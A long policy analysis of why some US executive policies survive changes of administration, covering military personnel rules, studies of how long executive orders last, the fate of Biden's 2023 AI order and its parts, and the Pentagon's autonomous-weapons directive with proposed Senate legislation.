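1. The defence secretary decides to open or close a category of job to women.
2. He sends Congress a report that explains the change. For ground combat jobs, it must also analyse what the change means for the law that makes only men register for the draft.
3. He waits thirty days.
4. Unless Congress passes a statute to stop him, he goes ahead.

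Carter's change could therefore begin on 2 January 2016. The delay was a minor obstacle because Congress did not need to approve the change. To block it, Congress would have had to pass a bill that President Obama could veto. Notice still gives opponents time to hold hearings, and it makes a secretary give written reasons that a court can later read. The analysis of the military draft raises the awkward question of whether men-only registration is still constitutional, because the Supreme Court upheld it in 1981 on the ground that women could not serve in combat.

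No such duty applied to the transgender rules. Hegseth stopped new enlistments eleven days after Trump signed his order.

Section 652 also covers jobs that the department closes to women again, but a secretary can reduce the number of women in combat without closing any jobs. In March 2025 Hegseth told the services to set a single physical standard for men and women in combat jobs. The Army then introduced a fitness test with one passing score for both sexes in 21 combat specialties. In September Hegseth told generals that combat jobs would use the highest male standard, and that he would accept having no women qualify for some of them. He also abolished the committee that had advised the department on women in the services since 1951.

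A 1993 law offers partial protection by requiring the department to notify Congress and wait sixty days before it changes a job's standards in a way that it expects to raise or lower the number of women in that job by at least 10 per cent. The department makes that forecast itself, so it can avoid the requirement by predicting a smaller effect.

NPR reported in January 2026 that the Pentagon had ordered a six-month review of how women had affected ground combat units. The review was to collect data on training, performance, casualties and unit climate. Every post was still formally open to women when it began. The findings could support closing posts again or remove the case for doing so, and the review would give the department the record of considered judgement that courts weigh heavily.

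### Why one rule kept changing and the other did not

| | Transgender service | Women in ground combat |
|---|---|---|
| Time in force | Open from 2016 to 2019 and from 2021 to 2025 | Closed under the 1994 rule for 19 years; every post open since January 2016 |
| People integrated | About 4,240 with a diagnosis | About 3,800 in Army combat branches and 700 in the Marine Corps, according to NPR |
| Party pattern | Democrats opened service and Trump restricted it, each time | Administrations of both parties opened jobs |
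| Steps needed to reverse | An order and new medical standards | A report to Congress and thirty days' wait, or higher physical standards |
| Effect on those serving | Discharge | A move to another job, or discharge |

The number of people integrated explains little here, because the two groups are about the same size. Both are also far too small for their removal to disrupt the forces as much as resegregating the Army would have. Losing a few thousand trained people hurts the units they leave, but a determined secretary can accept that harm.

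Transgender service divides the parties much more than women in combat does. In a January 2013 Gallup poll, about three-quarters of Americans supported letting women serve in combat, including majorities of both parties. In a 2025 Gallup poll, more than four-fifths of Democrats favoured transgender service, but only about a quarter of Republicans did. A new president usually replaces the department's leaders, and if the parties disagree sharply about a rule, the new leaders are likely to want it gone. Reversing it can also please their voters quickly and with little effort. On such a divisive issue, a rule that is easy to reverse will tend to last only until the other party wins.

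Hegseth's confirmation shows how support in both parties can protect a rule. In November 2024 he said on a podcast that women should not serve in combat roles. He then needed Republican votes in a closely divided Senate. Joni Ernst, a Republican senator who had led an Army National Guard company during the Iraq war, pressed him on this. He told her at his hearing that women would keep access to ground combat jobs if standards stayed high. She voted for him, and he was confirmed by one vote. No Republican senator got a similar promise about transgender troops. His later focus on standards fits what he told Ernst, though he may also have preferred it because it avoids an open legal fight over sex discrimination.

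Two cases cannot show how much each of these differences mattered. Women in combat had broader support, a notice requirement and stronger constitutional protection, since courts examine sex discrimination more strictly than most other distinctions. Women also make up nearly a fifth of the active forces, so many more people have a stake in the rule. Any one of these might have been enough to deter a reversal. It would also be circular to use the reversals themselves as evidence of partisan division. Polls provide separate evidence, but opinion can follow policy as well as drive it. Republican support for transgender service was higher in 2019 than in 2025.

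As with gay and lesbian service, legal form does not explain the difference, and here headcount does not either. The opening of combat posts to women has also survived one real test. As defense secretary, Mattis doubted that mixed infantry units would work and had the power to propose closing the posts to women. He left them open while restricting transgender service under the same president.

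## How long executive orders last, and what survived of the 2023 US order on AI

Military personnel rules are an unusual sample because presidents have fought over them in public. Political scientists studying US executive orders in general found that about three-quarters of those issued since 1937 were never revoked. That figure overstates how secure orders are, because many of the unrevoked ones no longer have any effect. President Joe Biden's 2023 order on artificial intelligence lasted less than fifteen months.

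### How researchers measure survival

An average of how long orders last would be misleading, because most are still in force and nobody knows when they will end. An order signed in 2010 and still in force in 2013 had lasted at least three years, but it might last fifty more. Survival analysis, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can handle such unfinished cases. Researchers take the orders that had lasted a given number of years and calculate what share a president revoked in the following year. Statisticians call this yearly risk the hazard. A statistical model then estimates how much a circumstance, such as a change of party in the White House, raises or lowers the hazard.

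*To Revoke or Not Revoke* (Thrower, 2017) applied this method to orders from 1937 to 2013. Thrower looked at features fixed on the day of signing, such as whether a statute supported the order, and conditions that change later, such as who is president. Orders tended to last longer if the president issued them while the other party controlled Congress, or if a statute strongly supported them. They were less likely to survive under a president who disagreed with the one who signed them.

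Knowt's *Thrower 2017 AJPS- To Revoke or Not Revoke*, a set of study notes on the article, puts the yearly risk of revocation 20 per cent lower for orders issued under divided government and 30 per cent lower for orders based on a recent statute. Such notes may contain mistakes, so these numbers are only a rough guide. Reductions of this size would have a modest effect on how many orders survive. If presidents revoked 2 per cent of the surviving orders each year, 67 per cent would remain after twenty years. If the yearly risk were 30 per cent lower, at 1.4 per cent, 75 per cent would remain.

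Lowande and Poznansky, in *Executive Action that Lasts*, corrected errors in Thrower's data, extended the data to January 2021, and reran her analysis. They could make the effect of each main political predictor positive, negative or indistinguishable from zero by changing which other variables they included. Disagreement between the president who signed an order and the current president was the most robust predictor.

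They therefore asked the simpler question of whether a president revoked an order during the next full presidential term. The baseline chance of revocation was 11 per cent. It rose by about 4.5 percentage points if the next president came from the other party, and by about 3 points if the order dated from a time when one party held both Congress and the presidency. So even after a change of party, most orders survived the next term.

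Researchers disagree about why orders issued under divided government last longer. Thrower, in *Executive Order Formation and the Duration of Policy*, argues that having to write an order in the face of opposition leads to higher quality and wider agreement. Presidents may also choose different subjects for their orders. A president with a friendly Congress can pass his most important policies as statutes and use orders to fill in the details, while one with a hostile Congress has to use orders for policies he cares about and may pick those most likely to win defenders.

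A change of party now seems to affect reversals of executive orders more than it did for most of the period in the data. George Mason University's *A Study of Presidential Power* (2017) reported that the average number of reversals per year had not differed much after a change of party. The following counts suggest that this has changed. They come from *Between Two Fires*, an unsigned manuscript on how presidents alter orders, and Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*.

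| New president | Predecessor's orders revoked | Period counted |
|---|---|---|
| George W. Bush | 25 | First year, 2001 |
| Barack Obama | 9 | 2009 |
| Donald Trump | 11 | On taking office in 2017 |
| Joe Biden | 42 | First 100 days, 2021 |
| Donald Trump | 91 | January and February 2025 |

The last two periods have the highest totals, even though they are the shortest of the clearly dated ones. The Washington Times (2026) reports that Trump had reversed 62 per cent of Biden's orders by January 2026. A survival rate based mostly on orders from the last century is therefore weak evidence that a contested order signed today will last.

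### One order made 360 revocations

In 1986 Ronald Reagan signed Executive Order 12553, which revoked more than 360 earlier orders and accounts for about 23 per cent of all the revocations in Thrower's original data. It revoked more than five times as many orders as Trump's order of 20 January 2025, which revoked 67 of Biden's executive orders, although Lawfare describes Trump's list as the most extensive set of revocations in a single order.

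That percentage and the three-quarters survival rate come from different versions of the data, so they cannot be combined directly. The counts can be compared, however, because the extended version also includes Reagan's order. That version covers about 6,500 orders and 1,600 revocations, so no president revoked the other 4,900 orders, or 75 per cent. Excluding the 360 orders that Reagan revoked leaves 6,140 orders and 1,240 revocations, and raises the share never revoked to 80 per cent. Leaving out his order also weakened Thrower's main results.

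Reagan's order had little effect on policy. The White House described the 360 orders it revoked as "obsolete or inactive", and newspapers reported it mainly because it set a record. Before then, a researcher would have counted all 360 as survivors, even though many had had no effect for decades. Nobody has done a similar clean-up since, so the 4,900 orders still formally in force probably include many more obsolete ones.

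### Orders that stand without effect, and effects that outlast orders

Revocation counts also leave out amendments. According to *Between Two Fires*, presidents later altered half of the orders issued between 1949 and 2013. They amended 21 per cent, revoked 31 per cent and superseded 9 per cent, with some orders in more than one group. Most amendments were minor, and fewer than 1 per cent essentially rewrote the order. An order can therefore stay in force with changed content, but presidents who want a large change usually revoke it.

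In other cases, a president revokes an order but cannot undo what it did. The US government gives surplus military equipment to local police forces. In 2015, after protests over armoured vehicles on the streets of Ferguson, Missouri, Obama ordered the recall of tracked armoured vehicles, grenade launchers and bayonets, among other items. Police forces returned them within six months. The Defense Department did not want most of this equipment and scrapped much of it, and the National Guard in Michigan blew up the old vehicles in target practice. Trump revoked the order in 2017, but the distribution of equipment did not noticeably change, because much of what Obama had recalled no longer existed.

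Lowande and Poznansky use this case to explain a pattern in their data. Presidents revoked 21 per cent of the orders that directly moved, released or assigned government property or staff, and 30 per cent of those that set rules or called for reports. A successor gains less from revoking an order if the land has already been sold or the weapons scrapped. Most orders in the late 1930s and the 1940s dealt directly with property and staff, but only about a fifth have done so since the Reagan years, which leaves modern orders more exposed to revocation.

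The classification depends on what an order was meant to do, not on what happened afterwards. Many orders about land or pay are also too routine for anyone to want to reverse. Still, the difference fits the Army's history. Truman's order set a rule, which would probably put it in the more fragile group, but carrying it out reorganised hundreds of units.

Agencies can also keep following a policy out of habit after the order behind it is revoked. The political scientist Andrew Rudalevige, quoted in *Why Revoking Trump’s Executive Orders Isn’t Enough To Undo Their Effects* (2021), said that revoking an order "doesn't just automatically flip the switch", because officials have already rewritten their procedures and grown used to them. On immigration, for example, Biden had to rebuild agencies whose staff had spent four years looking for reasons to refuse applicants.

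### Would a statute have lasted longer?

Statutes seem to outlast executive orders, but their legal status may not be the whole reason. Foster argues in *Persistent unilateral action* that the two start out with different supporters. A group with strong political backing can get a statute through Congress, and the same backing later protects it. A weak group has to settle for an order from a friendly president, and is often still weak when a hostile one takes office. Orders would then be revoked more often than statutes even if both were equally easy to repeal.

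Foster sets this out in a mathematical model with two rounds. Call the existing policy 0, and let negative numbers stand for what the group wants. In the first round a friendly president can move policy to −0.5 by order, while Congress can go further but will do so only under enough pressure. In the second round a new president and Congress both start out wanting +1, and lobbying from each side shifts what they will accept. With one of Foster's sets of example values, if the president acted by order in the first round, policy ends up at

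1 + A − β

where A is the opponents' initial advantage in lobbying resources and β is how much the order itself has shifted the balance towards the group.

If the two sides start out equal, A is 0 and the group gets only an order. If the order doesn't make the group stronger, β is also 0, and the new government moves policy to +1. But if β is 2, because the order has created an industry with money to spend, policy ends up at −1, further in the group's direction than the order went. A group that starts with a lobbying advantage of 2 gets a statute at −1 in the first round, and the statute stays in place.

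Foster's main example of an order that created its own defenders is a set of memoranda in which Obama's Justice Department told federal prosecutors to leave state-licensed cannabis businesses mostly alone. The businesses grew, paid taxes and hired lobbyists. When Attorney General Jeff Sessions rescinded the memoranda in January 2018, Cory Gardner, a Republican senator from Colorado who had opposed legalisation in 2012, blocked the department's nominees for three months until he received a promise that it would not interfere with his state's industry. By January 2020 there was no sign of a federal crackdown. The rule against giving US foreign aid to organisations that provide or promote abortion created no comparable industry, and since the 1980s Republican presidents have imposed it and Democratic ones have lifted it.

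Foster accepts that statutes may also be harder to repeal for legal reasons. Obama's repeal of the ban on gay troops suggests that they are, since it was slow even though his party controlled both houses of Congress. Foster's argument is more useful for explaining why some orders survive a hostile president and others don't.

### Executive Order 11246

Lyndon Johnson signed Executive Order 11246 in September 1965. It barred federal contractors from discriminating by race, colour, religion or national origin, and required them to take active steps to ensure equal opportunity. Johnson added sex in 1967, and Obama added sexual orientation and gender identity in 2014. An office in the Labor Department checked that contractors complied, and could ask the government to stop doing business with those that did not.

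The order had already survived one serious attack. In 1985 Edwin Meese, Reagan's attorney general, wanted to end the numerical hiring goals that the department required of contractors. The labour secretary, William Brock, opposed him, as did many members of Congress and the National Association of Manufacturers, whose members had built their personnel policies around the rules. Reagan did not change the order.

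Trump revoked Executive Order 11246 on 21 January 2025, when it was 59 years old. He let contractors keep following the old rules for ninety days but did not require them to. The Labor Department had written detailed regulations to carry out the order, and formally repealing them would take months. But within days the department told its staff to stop enforcing them, because the order had been their legal basis. Regulations do little to preserve an order if they have no other legal authority.

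The same office also enforced two statutes from the 1970s that require contractors to recruit disabled people and certain veterans, and both remained law. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 still prohibits employers from discriminating by race or sex, whether or not they have federal contracts. Contractors no longer had the separate duty to examine their own hiring and to submit to government checks before anyone had complained.

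Age had not made Johnson's order hard to remove. It needed officials to audit companies every year, so its effect could end when they stopped. Truman's order, by contrast, led the Army to integrate its units, and they stayed integrated without further effort. Large employers still had staff and procedures for complying with Johnson's order in 2025, as they had in 1985, but this time the president was willing to ignore any objections.

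### The 2023 order on AI

Biden signed Executive Order 14110, on the "safe, secure, and trustworthy" development and use of AI, on 30 October 2023. It followed pledges leading developers had made to the White House that July, and gave federal agencies more than a hundred tasks, most due within a year. The Republican platform for the 2024 election promised to repeal the order, but the libertarian Cato Institute's *Cato Handbook on Executive Orders* (2024) listed it as one to amend.

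Trump revoked the 2023 order on his first day back in office. That cancelled Biden's instructions to agencies, but not everything the agencies had done to carry them out. In another order three days later, Trump told his advisers to review that work and told agencies to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy of promoting American dominance in AI.

#### Reporting by developers

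The order's most demanding requirement applied to private companies. The Defense Production Act, a 1950 statute, lets the president collect information from industries that matter to national defence. Biden used it to require reports from any company training, or planning to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which was more than any publicly known model had used at the time. Companies had to describe their training plans, their protections against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and the results of tests in which experts tried to make the model do dangerous things. Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report them.

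The Commerce Department began collecting this information in early 2024. In September it proposed a regulation that would have required reports every three months, but it had not issued a final version when Trump took office. The duty to report therefore still depended on the order and ended with it. If the department had finished the regulation, the new administration would have had to take at least some further steps to remove it. The revocation did not affect the Defense Production Act, so a later president could use it to demand the same information again if Congress keeps the act in force.

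#### The AI Safety Institute and CAISI

The AI Safety Institute tested advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone launch a cyberattack or make a biological weapon. Commerce Secretary Gina Raimondo announced the institute two days after Biden signed the order, and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal laboratory that develops measurements and technical standards. The order gave NIST much of the work but did not create the institute, so revoking the order did not close it.

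By January 2025 the institute had staff, and Congress had set aside up to $10 million for it in the 2024 budget. In August 2024 OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading developers, had agreed to give it access to major new models before and after release. That October, dozens of companies, universities and non-profit groups asked Congress to put the institute into statute, but Congress had not done so by the end of the year.

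The institute's first director left in February 2025. In June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and said officials had used national security as a cover for censorship and regulation. But he kept its voluntary agreements with developers and its tests for cyber, biological and chemical risks. He also told it to assess foreign AI systems and to resist what he considered burdensome regulation abroad. In September it published an evaluation of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek and judged them less capable and less secure than American ones.

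The organisation and much of its technical work survived, with a purpose that better suited the new government. Testing whether a model can help build a weapon is useful to an administration worried about China as well as to one worried about accidents. The centre's legal position is still weak, because a commerce secretary can shrink or close it as well as rename it.

On 2 June 2026 Trump signed an executive order on voluntary federal access to frontier models. Biden's reporting rule was mandatory, but access under the new order depends on the developer's consent, as it did under the institute's 2024 agreements. The new order shows that a government that rejected Biden's approach still saw a use for examining the most capable models.

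#### The budget office's rules for agencies

Biden's order also told the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that oversees federal agencies, to set rules for the government's own use of AI. The office issued them in March 2024 as memorandum M-24-10 and replaced them in April 2025 with M-25-21, which kept more of the original than might be expected after a change of administration.

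| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Officials in charge | A chief AI officer in each agency, and governance boards in the large ones | The same |
| Public record | A yearly list of each agency's uses of AI | The same |
| Uses that need safeguards | Those affecting people's rights or safety, in two categories | "High-impact" uses, in one category |
| Safeguards kept | Testing before use, impact assessment, monitoring, trained staff and human oversight | The same, in simpler form |
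| Safeguards dropped | Checks for unequal effects on different groups; telling people when AI contributed to a decision against them; a chance to opt out where practicable | |
| Deadline for the safeguards | 1 December 2024 | April 2026 |

Statutes explain some of this continuity. The AI in Government Act of 2020 required the budget office to issue guidance on AI, and a 2022 statute required agencies to list how they used it. Trump had already ordered agencies to make such lists in December 2020. The budget office therefore still had to have some AI policy after Trump revoked Biden's order, but Congress had left most of the content to the office.

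The new deadline also weakened the rules for a time, which can be easy to miss because the two documents are formally continuous. Agencies should already have had safeguards in place when Trump took office, but M-25-21 gave them another year. Someone whose benefit application went through a faulty system in the summer of 2025 could not rely on those safeguards, because the agency did not yet have to apply them.

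#### Work already finished

Many of the order's tasks were reports, guidelines or pilot projects, and the Biden White House announced in October 2024 that agencies had completed every task due in the first year. Revoking the order could not undo what people had learned from this work. Companies could still use NIST's guide to the risks of generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images or other content. Another Commerce Department agency had studied models whose weights anyone can download and advised against restricting them for now, a conclusion that suited Trump's advisers.

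The National Science Foundation had also started a pilot programme that gives researchers access to computing power, data and AI models, some donated by companies. The programme continued under Trump, whose administration supported it in its AI plan of July 2025. In the same plan, the administration told NIST to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from its main framework for managing AI risks. A finished document like this can stay in use while its publisher revises it, and older copies still circulate.

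Biden's order had also called for a separate memorandum on AI and national security, which he issued in October 2024. Revoking the order did not revoke the memorandum.

### The chip export rule

On 15 January 2025, five days before Biden left office, the Commerce Department published a regulation, known as the diffusion rule, on exports of advanced AI chips. Under it, eighteen close allies could buy chips with few limits, most other countries faced caps, and China, Russia and other countries under US arms embargoes remained largely shut out. The rule also restricted exports of the weights of the most powerful closed models. Companies had to comply with most of it from 15 May.

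Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, criticized the rule before it was published, and governments in the middle group objected to being treated as less than allies. On 13 May, two days before the compliance date, the department announced it was rescinding the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it.

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts these regulations from the Administrative Procedure Act's requirements for notice and comment and from its provisions on court review, which are the usual obstacles to repealing a regulation. Biden's officials used that freedom to issue the rule quickly in their last week, and Trump's used it to abandon the rule just as quickly.

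The four-month delay before companies had to comply gave them time to prepare, but it also gave opponents time to lobby against the rule while it had few beneficiaries to defend it. If the rule had taken effect a year earlier, some companies would have built data centres in the favoured countries because of it, and they might have objected to losing that advantage.

### Why some parts survived

| Part | Staff and money in January 2025 | Outside users | Fit with Trump's aims | Result |
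|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer reporting | Existing Commerce staff | None outside government | Poor: a burden on companies | Ended with the order |
| AI Safety Institute | Its own staff and up to $10 million for 2024 | Developers that shared models | Partial: useful on security, but not under the name "safety" | Renamed, with a new purpose |
| Rules for agencies' own AI | AI officers across the government | People affected by agency decisions, who had little organised influence | Good on wider use of AI, poor on discrimination | Replaced, with much of the structure kept |
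| Computing for researchers | Federal funds and donations from companies | Universities | Good | Continued |
| Chip export rule | Existing export-control staff | Few before the compliance date | Poor: it limited sales to friendly countries | Rescinded |

Having enough staff did not by itself save a policy, since the department that abandoned the chip rule had plenty of people to enforce it. Outside users seem to have helped the institute, because developers had asked for it to continue, whereas few were likely to ask for more reporting. But the parts with the most users also tended to suit the new government, so we cannot separate the two influences using the table.

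The budget office included chief AI officers, yearly lists, testing and checks for discrimination in the same memorandum, and agencies had the same staff to carry them out. The new administration wanted agencies to use more AI, and kept the officers and tests that would help them do so. It opposed diversity policies, and dropped the checks for discrimination. Statutes required the lists, but not the officers' continued role or most of the tests, so most of what stayed probably did so because it fit the new administration's aims.

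## US military rules on autonomous weapons and who can rewrite them

On 5 June 2026, President Trump rescinded President Biden's memorandum on AI and national security, which had survived the revocation of Biden's executive order on AI. The same day, Trump told his defence secretary to rewrite Directive 3000.09, the Defense Department's main policy on weapons that select and attack targets by themselves. No statute fixes what the directive must contain, so the department can change it without a vote in Congress or a period for public comment.

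### What the directive requires

Ashton Carter, then deputy defence secretary, signed the Department of Defense's directive on autonomous weapons in November 2012, and a later deputy secretary, Kathleen Hicks, reissued it in January 2023. The reissued version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), defines a weapon as autonomous if, once activated, it "can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator". A weapon is semi-autonomous if it is meant to attack only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has chosen.

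Both kinds of weapon must be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. The directive does not define "appropriate", and it does not require a person to approve each attack. A commander can exercise judgment beforehand by deciding where to send a weapon, for how long and against what. Other requirements are meant to keep the weapon within those limits. The weapon must finish its attack within the time and area the commander intended, or break off or ask for instructions. It must pass realistic tests against an enemy who adapts, and trained operators must be able to understand its controls and switch its functions off.

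Unless it is exempt, an autonomous weapon also needs approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again before the forces put it into use. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part in both reviews, joined by the under secretary for research in the first and the under secretary for acquisition in the second. They check, among other things, that the design leaves room for human judgement and that lawyers have examined the weapon. The invented examples below show which weapons are exempt.

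| Example | How the directive would classify it | Senior review |
|---|---|---|
| A missile that homes in on an aircraft the pilot has chosen | Semi-autonomous | No |
| A ship's gun that shoots down a salvo of incoming missiles while a sailor can stop it | Supervised defence of a crewed platform | No |
| The same kind of gun protecting an uncrewed boat | Supervised defence of an uncrewed vessel | No |
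| A jammer that picks out enemy drones and disables their radios | Non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment | No |
| A drone that searches a valley and attacks any tank of a given model | Autonomous | Yes |
| An approved drone that engineers have adapted to attack a substantially different kind of target | Modified autonomous weapon | Yes, again |

Any of the four officials involved in the reviews may ask the deputy defence secretary to waive them in "cases of urgent military need". The human-judgement standard, the testing rules and each service's duty to carry out a legal review still apply after a waiver, but senior officials no longer check that the weapon meets the standard.

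Members of Congress have wanted to know when the Department of Defense waives its senior review of autonomous weapons. *Notification of Waivers Under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09*, a provision reproduced in AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, would amend Title 10 of the US Code to require reports of these waivers. That requirement would depend on the department's own policy. If a new directive dropped the senior review, there would be no waivers to report.

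The directive does not ban any type of weapon. Defensive systems are exempt from senior review only when they attack equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets must go through that review, but the reviewers may approve it. The directive does not apply to cyber weapons, mines or unarmed drones.

### Changing what the words mean

The 2012 version defined an autonomous weapon as one that acts without further intervention by a "human operator", as FAS, an American research group on security policy, reported at the time. The 2023 version dropped the word "human", which probably changed nothing because the glossary defines an operator as a person. But if a later glossary allowed software to count as an operator, a weapon that attacked targets chosen by another AI system could qualify as semi-autonomous and skip senior review, even with the sentence about human judgement unchanged.

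A smaller edit could have a similar effect. The glossary specifies that a type of target, such as a particular model of tank, is not a "specific target group". Without that sentence, the department could argue that an officer who told a drone to attack any tank of that model had already selected the targets. The drone in the table would then count as semi-autonomous, and its makers would no longer need the approval of three senior officials.

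The 2023 revision was not an exercise of this kind, since it kept the human-judgement standard almost word for word. Michael Horowitz, a Pentagon official who worked on it, had told the trade publication Breaking Defense that the directive's basic approach "remains sound". Some definitions may well need work. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, argues for updating them because people cannot agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. To tell whether an update had tightened or loosened the policy, a reader would have to check the glossary as closely as the policy itself.

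### Trump orders a new version

Trump's order, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), criticised earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy" that had slowed the military's use of AI. It also made demands on companies that sell AI to the government. Some of these companies' contracts cite Directive 3000.09.

NSPM-11 replaced Biden's National Security Memorandum 25 "and associated guidance". That guidance appears to include an October 2024 framework that prohibited certain uses of AI, such as removing humans from actions critical to a president's decision to use nuclear weapons. Trump gave officials 90 days to write a new policy on governing AI in national security systems and called for a classified annex.

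He gave the defence secretary the same 90 days, until 3 September, to update Directive 3000.09. The new version must respect the chain of command and fit the policies in NSPM-11, which include making AI "reliable, robust, steerable, and controllable". The memorandum does not use the phrase "human judgment". Its nearest equivalent is controllability, defined as the ability to monitor a system and "take corrective action as needed". An operator who watches a drone attack and can call it off has control in that sense, even if no person chose the target. The department could still keep the old standard, but NSPM-11 does not require it to.

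The department appears not to have published a new version by early December 2026, three months after the deadline. The Romanian newspaper Adevărul, relaying the Washington Post in *SUA și Rusia au slăbit regulile privind controlul armelor autonome*, reported that the update was not public at the end of September. The department may be late, or it may have issued the update without publishing it, so the old and new texts cannot be compared. NSPM-11 ordered an update and did not cancel the directive, so the 2023 version presumably applies until the department replaces it. Nobody outside the government can sue over the missed deadline, because the memorandum ends with the usual clause stating that it creates no enforceable rights.

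In June the law firm Crowell & Moring suggested that the update might "radically" change American policy (*National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, 2026). In a letter to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth, the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego warned that a quick rewrite could endanger American and allied troops if it shortened testing or reduced human judgement (Gallego, 2026). He asked, among other things, how the new directive would prevent friendly fire. Both were reacting to the order and the deadline, since nobody outside the department had seen a draft.

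International talks give a hint of what the administration wants. At United Nations negotiations in Geneva in September, American and Russian diplomats got several provisions removed from a draft agreement on autonomous weapons, according to Adevărul. One would have required a person to verify AI-identified targets before an attack, and another would have required the weapons to work predictably. This is only weak evidence about the directive, because a government may reject an international obligation and still follow a similar rule at home.

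The talks have also not yet produced an outside limit on what the department can write. The directive tells people who use these weapons to obey applicable treaties, so a binding treaty would have applied whatever the new version contained. Nearly 100 countries wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Israel and Russia were among those opposed, and the talks required everyone's agreement. Mother Jones' *We Like War Too Much to Agree on Autonomous Weapon Regulations* (2026) reported that a conference in November gave negotiators two more years.

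NSPM-11's requirement that the department review the directive every year may have a longer-lasting effect. The 2012 version stood for ten years, through two changes of party in the White House. An annual review does not oblige anyone to change the text, but it brings the directive before the defence secretary each year and gives officials who dislike a provision a regular chance to remove it.

### A new targeting doctrine

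The military can also move away from a rule by writing a different document. In April 2026 the Joint Staff revised its doctrine on joint targeting, the procedures American forces use to decide what to attack. It did not publish the revision, but Bloomberg News obtained it, and NDTV carried the report under the title *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*.

The doctrine describes current practice as "human in the loop", meaning a person initiates each action. A new chapter on the future predicts "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", and suggests that the speed of war and rivals' progress may require "completely autonomous systems". It also warns of "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and calls for clear ethical guidelines, but does not provide any. The revision also added material on reducing harm to civilians.

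A Pentagon official told Bloomberg that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". The official added that the department's AI does not select or strike targets autonomously, and that commanders "remain in charge of every decision". NOTUS's *The U.S. Military's AI Policy Is Up For Debate* quotes a statement that attributes the human-in-the-loop principle to Directive 3000.09.

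Both statements may describe what the forces do today, but the directive does not require that practice and includes a procedure for approving weapons that attack without further human intervention. The doctrine does not contradict the directive on this point, because a weapon that starts an attack while a person monitors it can pass senior review.

The doctrine could still change what the directive means in practice. If staff officers learn to plan attacks that AI starts and people monitor, monitoring may come to seem an "appropriate" level of judgement without anyone editing the directive. Outsiders would also struggle to notice, because the latest public version of the doctrine dates from 2018 and the military has revised it at least twice since.

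The directive also requires AI in weapons to comply with the department's 2020 ethical principles and its responsible AI strategy. A secretary who rewrote the strategy would change what the directive requires of a weapon without amending the directive.

Compliance with this supporting guidance is already uneven. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, published a review of ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects. It asked an official from each project about six principles for responsible AI from a 2021 department memo. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) says that most teams had taken at least initial steps to follow the principles. But four officials said their project's requirements did not match the principles, and three did not know whether anyone would keep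 monitoring the system once in use. Alissa Czyz, who directed the review, explained that the 2021 document is "a memo" and "not a department instruction".

Ten projects are too few to represent all 300, and some were at an early stage. The staffing figures are easier to interpret. In 2023, the office that helps teams apply the principles had permission to hire ten people. By February 2026 it had filled three posts, and the department was unlikely to fill the rest. The principles remained in force, but project teams had few people to ask how to apply them.

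### What the Senate committee would write into law

The Senate Armed Services Committee finished its draft of the defence act for fiscal 2027 on 10 June, five days after Trump signed NSPM-11. The draft's AI provisions largely follow a bill by Democrats Jack Reed and Chris Coons, which the committee's Republican majority agreed to include. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) sets out the main provisions, which go beyond the directive in several places.

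| Subject | Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Human role | Design must allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" | The department must ensure that people exercise it, and keep "ultimate human responsibility" |
| Stopping a weapon | Operators need clear procedures to deactivate functions | Operators must be able to supervise the weapon, intervene and take manual control |
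| Records | Relevant staff must be able to audit the technology | The weapon must keep records of the data and logic behind its choice of targets |
| Senior review | Required, with exemptions and a waiver | The existing process becomes law |
| Failures | Monitoring after the weapon enters service | A central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses |
| Nuclear weapons | No specific rule | No use of AI in a decision to launch or detonate one |
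| Who can change it | The defence secretary or deputy | Congress |

The draft also urges the department to "maximize uses" of AI, so it would not slow the military's adoption of the technology in general. The committee left out Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose targets for nuclear weapons, so the draft would not keep AI out of nuclear planning altogether.

A committee draft has no legal force. Congress appears not to have passed the final act by early December 2026, and it is unclear whether the act will include the AI provisions. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* reported doubts about whether the act would back one idea in the committee's draft, a new command for autonomous warfare.

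The department does not intend to wait for Congress before setting up that command, which Hegseth announced on 30 September. Without new legislation, he "can delegate available authorities as necessary", according to a planning memo quoted in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026). A full combatant command needs a statute, but he can assign much of the work and many of the people before Congress passes one. Once thousands of officers have built careers around autonomous weapons, they will have a stake in the rules on those weapons, and Congress may find the rules harder to tighten.

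### How Congress codified the rules on interrogation

Congress has already turned one contested wartime policy from an executive order into a statute. After the September 2001 attacks, the CIA used waterboarding, a form of simulated drowning, and other brutal methods on prisoners. In 2005 Congress restricted the Defense Department, but not the CIA, to the interrogation techniques in the Army's field manual. In 2008 President George W. Bush vetoed a bill that would have extended the restriction to the CIA.

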